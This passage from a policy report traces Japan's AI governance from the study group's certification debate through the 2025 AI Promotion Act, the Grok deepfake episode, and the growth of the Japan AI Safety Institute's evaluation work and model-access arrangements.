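Takamura also pointed out that Japan had no clear link between its AI rules and international standards. In the EU, the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that go with its laws. Takamura wanted Japan to discuss whether it needed an equivalent body. One member of the study group supported designing rules and standards together, but thought questions of equality and human dignity needed more than the ordinary standards process. The interim report calls for an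 active strategy on international standards but does not propose a Japanese equivalent.

### The dispute over certification

Companies and industry groups commented heavily on certification in the consultation. Amazon said that independent auditing of AI did not yet have the necessary foundations because auditors had no professional standards, no bodies guaranteed the quality of their work, and many technical standards were still under discussion. Without a common benchmark, it argued, the quality of audits would vary greatly.

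Microsoft also thought the standards were immature, unlike those for cybersecurity and privacy. It wanted to limit certification to high-risk uses, because the cost might keep start-ups out of the market, and it did not want companies to have to publish audit results. The Business Software Alliance preferred thorough internal impact assessments of high-risk uses for the time being. Hitachi considered third-party technical certification extremely difficult and suggested concentrating on organisations' management instead.

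SoftBank wanted the government to quickly start discussing a certification system. It hoped certification would spread safe AI that respected Japan's culture, language and history. It suggested considering where a provider kept its data and how easily customers could resolve disputes. Some of these criteria would probably favour domestic companies. Google, by contrast, wanted any scheme to follow international standards. At the fifth meeting, a member of the study group had also recommended certification based on ISO standards, according to the AI制度研究会 (2024) minutes.

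NAFCA, an association of anime and film workers, was mainly concerned about training data. It said secrecy about the data had spread distrust of all generative AI, so that even a developer who had respected creators' rights could not prove it. One individual suggested an existing solution, the "Fairly Trained" certificate, which the image model Mitsua Likes had received for using only licensed training data.

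The two sides were partly discussing different kinds of certification. Immature standards are a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, because experts do not agree on how to measure safety. They are a weaker objection to certifying that a developer had permission to use its training data, because an auditor can check this against licences and records.

The objection also applies to self-assessment. If auditors have no common benchmark, neither do a company's own staff, and customers cannot easily compare the results. The software company Workday argued that companies could carry out impact assessments without waiting for technical standards, which is an advantage, but certification at least offers a check by someone other than the developer.

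The secretariat took no side and gave Amazon, Microsoft, the Business Software Alliance, SoftBank and NAFCA the same standard reply, that it had noted their opinions, which it expected to inform future policy. When JEITA suggested changing the text to say that certification should "desirably" allow people to judge AI's safety, the secretariat replied more specifically that the passage only described a possibility and was not a judgement about whether certification was desirable.

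## The AI Promotion Act and the growth of the institute, 2025 to 2026

The AI Promotion Act followed the study group's proposals closely. The House of Councillors passed the bill on 28 May 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025), and the government promulgated it on 4 June. The Act does not mention J-AISI, whose role changed later through cabinet plans. By 2026, the government wanted the institute to evaluate the most capable models itself.

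### What became law

The AI Promotion Act (2025), in Japanese Law Translation's official English text, has provisions corresponding to each of the study group's main proposals.

| Interim report | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|
| A central coordinating body that can ask ministries for cooperation | An AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every other minister (Articles 19 to 25) |
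| A voluntary guideline based on the Hiroshima AI Process | Government guidelines that follow international norms (Article 13) |
| Investigation of serious problems, followed by guidance, advice and public information | Analysis of cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, followed by guidance, advice and information (Article 16) |
| A legal basis for asking companies for information | A duty on companies to cooperate with government measures (Article 7) |
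| No new penalties | No penalties |
| Continued review of the legal system | A review of how the Act is working, with further measures if necessary (supplementary Article 2) |

The headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and incorporated administrative agencies. The IPA is one of these agencies, so the headquarters can ask it for documents and explanations about J-AISI's work.

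Article 7 covers anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, and makes no exception for foreign companies. These businesses "must cooperate" with the government, while research institutes and citizens only have to try to. A company that breaks this duty faces only guidance and perhaps bad publicity. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, calls the obligations on companies limited and notes that the government may publish relevant information.

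Article 16 is narrower in one respect than the group's proposal, which covered likely problems as well as those that had already occurred. The only specific cases it lists are those where AI has infringed people's rights and interests, although it also allows "other research and studies". If a model could help someone build a biological weapon but nobody had yet tried, officials would have to rely on that general wording, or on their power to collect information about trends in AI.

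The Act has no special rules for general-purpose models, no computing threshold and no requirement to test a model before release.

### Parliament's reservations and the government's case

Committees in both houses attached non-binding resolutions to the bill, neither of which mentions J-AISI. The resolutions show where members thought the law might prove too weak. In April 2025, the House of Representatives committee asked the government to consider effective measures against companies that ignored guidance on potentially serious risks. A month later, the House of Councillors committee made a similar request that included foreign companies. It also wanted officials to be able to detect accidents and likely accidents quickly. Both committees asked the government to consider regulation in proportion to the risk if existing laws and guidelines could not deal with a new danger.

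On deepfake pornography, especially images of children, the committees called for strict enforcement of current law, protection of victims and more requests to websites to remove illegal material. The upper house committee also wanted to make it easier for victims to file criminal complaints. Both asked the government to study further ways to make these measures effective.

The government defended its light approach mainly by pointing to Japan's slow start in AI. According to its summary of the bill, private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans. The government argued that the Penal Code and laws for specific sectors would continue to address harm, while the new law encouraged innovation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*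 describes the lack of strict rules and penalties as a deliberate choice to attract investment and experimentation.

The same summary gives public anxiety about AI as a second reason for legislating, which weakens the argument that slow adoption calls for light rules. If people avoid AI because they do not trust it, a law without penalties may do little to change their minds.

### The guideline, the first Basic Plan and the ruling party's proposal

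On 19 December 2025, the headquarters adopted the guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI required by Article 13. Ministries have prepared more specific guidelines consistent with it. As the study group had intended, the government uses the guideline to encourage voluntary action.

On 23 December the cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan, which the Act also requires. A Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026 quotes the plan's main passages on safety. The government promised to study deepfakes and their effects under Article 16, and to fundamentally strengthen J-AISI so that the institute could evaluate AI models technically and the government could use the results to understand risks and act on them. It planned to roughly double J-AISI's staff immediately, using the size of the British institute as the benchmark.

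The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had asked for much the same on 19 December, the day the headquarters discussed the plan. One goal of the urgent proposal by the party's AI and web3 subcommittee was for developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The other was for J-AISI to become better at evaluating cybersecurity, as both attackers and defenders began to use AI.

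The subcommittee expected J-AISI to rely at first on other public agencies and private organisations for the testing, and later to do it alone. It wanted the government to:

- expand the staff from 30 to 60, starting with money from the 2025 supplementary budget;
- have every ministry second staff to J-AISI, with several from those involved in digital policy;
- let J-AISI hire experts itself and pay them more than civil servants;
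- make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for J-AISI, with stable grants from the Cabinet Office and METI.

It did not name a sum for the grants.

This was a much larger role than the one in the interim report, which had J-AISI writing guidance while companies tested their own systems. The proposals on pay and hiring also dealt with a problem J-AISI had reported that February. However, the subcommittee did not propose requiring developers to submit their models, so a developer could decline to commission an evaluation or withhold a model it expected to do badly. An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason not to upset them, a risk similar to the regulatory capture that had worried the AI Strategy Team in 2024.

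### Grok and the first test of the Act

In January 2026 users of the social network X were producing sexualised images of real people with Grok, an AI tool made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements but had not yet received a reply. The government would consider every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). A Kyodo report carried by Bernama (2026) adds that the government wanted X to report its plans and might issue guidance under the AI law.

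Guidance under the Act was still only a possibility, so the Cabinet Office seems to have begun with an informal request, though Reuters called it a probe.

It is also hard to credit the request with any result, because xAI had announced on 14 January, two days before Onoda spoke, that it was blocking Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) attributes the change to widespread criticism. Japan was one of several countries pressing the company.

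The case exposed a weakness in the study group's policy on deepfakes. The group's three criminal cases each involved one offender, whom the police could pursue under existing law. Grok let a great many people make such images in a short time, and the quickest remedy was to change the product, which only the company could do. The Act at least gave the government a reason to approach the company directly and a further step it could threaten to take.

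Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had met its legal duties to protect people from illegal content (Ofcom, 2026). It continued the investigation after X announced the new restrictions, to find out what had gone wrong. The AI Promotion Act contains no comparable duty for Japanese officials to enforce, although X remains subject to Japan's platform law on removal requests.

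### J-AISI's evaluation tool

J-AISI spent much of 2025 making its guides usable for companies. In March it added material on systems that handle images and sound as well as text, along with detailed red-teaming procedures based on a trial with a prototype system. In September it released an evaluation tool with test data as free, open-source software, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Companies had found it difficult to turn the guides into specific test questions, and the tool does some of this for them.

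The tool follows the ten headings of J-AISI's evaluation guide, which include toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. Under "toxic output", for example, a company checks whether its system can withhold information useful for terrorism or crime. The company runs the tests itself and can adapt the questions to its product.

In October J-AISI set up a task force of about ten companies, including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks and Microsoft, to try the tool and suggest improvements. The task force also interviewed four experts in law and AI governance. Its conclusions are in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), published in April.

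The most serious problem was the lack of clear thresholds. A company could run the tests and still not know whether its system was safe enough to release, and the task force thought this uncertainty might delay the use of generative AI. Companies also struggled to justify the cost of safety work because they could not easily measure the return. The ready-made test data did not cover enough uses, and the task force wanted more material specific to Japan.

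The tool also had technical problems. It needed to deal better with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and with attacks that develop over several exchanges. The members suggested using several AI models to judge a system's answers, since a single model's judgments are biased and somewhat random. They also considered tests that examine a model's internal workings, but these were costly and technically difficult.

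The experts wanted companies to be able to use their test results as evidence that they had taken reasonable care. If courts accepted such evidence, testing would help a company defend itself after an accident. This could give companies a stronger reason to test, even though the AI Promotion Act does not require it.

The task force's summary includes suggestions for improving the tool but no safety scores for particular models. J-AISI had a common tool but no pass mark for it more than a year after a lawyer from ABEJA had told the study group that nobody could compare companies' red-teaming results.

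### Working groups and certification

In March 2025 J-AISI created a working group to try out safety evaluation in industry. More than 30 organisations joined its four subgroups, on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether something meets a standard). Each subgroup chose practical cases for evaluation and demonstration. The robotics subgroup also made a video and took part in the International Robot Exhibition. J-AISI's annual report describes these activities but not how safe the systems turned out to be.

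The conformity assessment group studied certification, which the study group had left as an open question. With a committee from certification and standards organisations, it examined how existing certification schemes might apply to AI, using teams of people and machines as its example. J-AISI staff discussed joint certification with specialists in several European countries, helped develop ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for assessing AI systems, and chaired the committees drafting Japanese versions of two related standards. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office paper still described third-party certification as something J-AISI would help build.

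On 14 October 2026 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, one of J-AISI's five partner organisations, announced that it was also developing tests, with Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet. The three are preparing a platform that automatically and repeatedly tests generative AI with borderline questions, and hope to have it running in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

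### International testing

The international network published reports on its second and third joint testing exercises in July 2025. The second exercise examined how to evaluate language models in many languages. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes their work more accurately.

The network has mostly produced agreement on methods. After more than a year of work, a document from its February 2026 meeting in India recorded a consensus on a fairly basic point, that every evaluation should have a clear purpose. In July the members met in Seoul as they completed their first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They were still discussing how to evaluate AI agents.

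J-AISI has also begun to work with individual countries. It held its first technical workshop with the South Korean institute on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. Thirty people took part, and the Korean side presented its work on red teaming for systems that handle more than text.

### New tasks for 30 people

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office paper set out what a stronger J-AISI would do. It would build a full environment for third-party evaluation with the IPA and other partners, and use it to assess whether misuse of new AI could cause serious harm. The institute would start with new products from companies that had signed memorandums with it, and move from language models to agents and robots. It would also collect reports of AI incidents, including those in power grids and transport, and share information on AI cyberattacks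 with the security and defence authorities.

The paper also specified who would do the technical work in government investigations, which the interim report had not. J-AISI would support inquiries under Article 16 into deepfakes, intellectual property infringement and discrimination in areas such as hiring. This is close to the AI Strategy Team's idea of an investigative role like the IPA's, except that the government would still run the inquiries.

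Members of the working group that discussed these plans doubted that J-AISI had enough staff to do everything. One thought it should give technical support on national security, but that it was open to debate whether it should handle the subject itself. Another suggested that the Cabinet Office might have to take over public communication about AI risks.

In March 2026 J-AISI still had about 30 staff, including part-timers, the same number as a year earlier, although the cabinet had promised three months before to double it immediately. J-AISI said the British institute had about 200 staff, and its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office about 60 each. It gave much the same reasons for its difficulty in recruiting as it had the year before.

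### The second Basic Plan and access to models

Advances in AI led the government to revise its AI Basic Plan. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the government published a draft in June 2026, six months after the first plan, with the risk of AI cyberattacks and models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

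The text put to the headquarters that month goes much further than the interim report on the most serious risks. It names large-scale failures caused by a chain of malfunctions, which the study group had called systemic risk, and autonomous cyberattacks that find unknown weaknesses in software. The government would warn operators of critical infrastructure, test protective measures in finance before extending them to other sectors, and use advanced AI to look for flaws in its own important systems. The police would lead the response to the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism.

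J-AISI was to actively evaluate high-performance AI to deter threats to national security, and to gather information on models' cyber capabilities. The government would recruit more technical experts and create a way for evaluation results to influence rules and guidelines. It also promised to use Article 16 more flexibly and to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act, to respond more effectively to advanced AI. The plan partly addressed the parliamentary committees' concerns, but it did not itself change the law or give J-AISI the power to demand a model.

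J-AISI relies on agreements for access to models. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. J-AISI describes the memorandum's purpose as cooperation towards a trusted AI ecosystem, and its account does not mention access to unreleased models.

The British institute tests frontier models before release by agreement with companies, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Like J-AISI, it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access has been under threat. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the institute would keep its early access after reports that the White House had restricted it (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). J-AISI would face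 the same risk with American models even if it had more staff.
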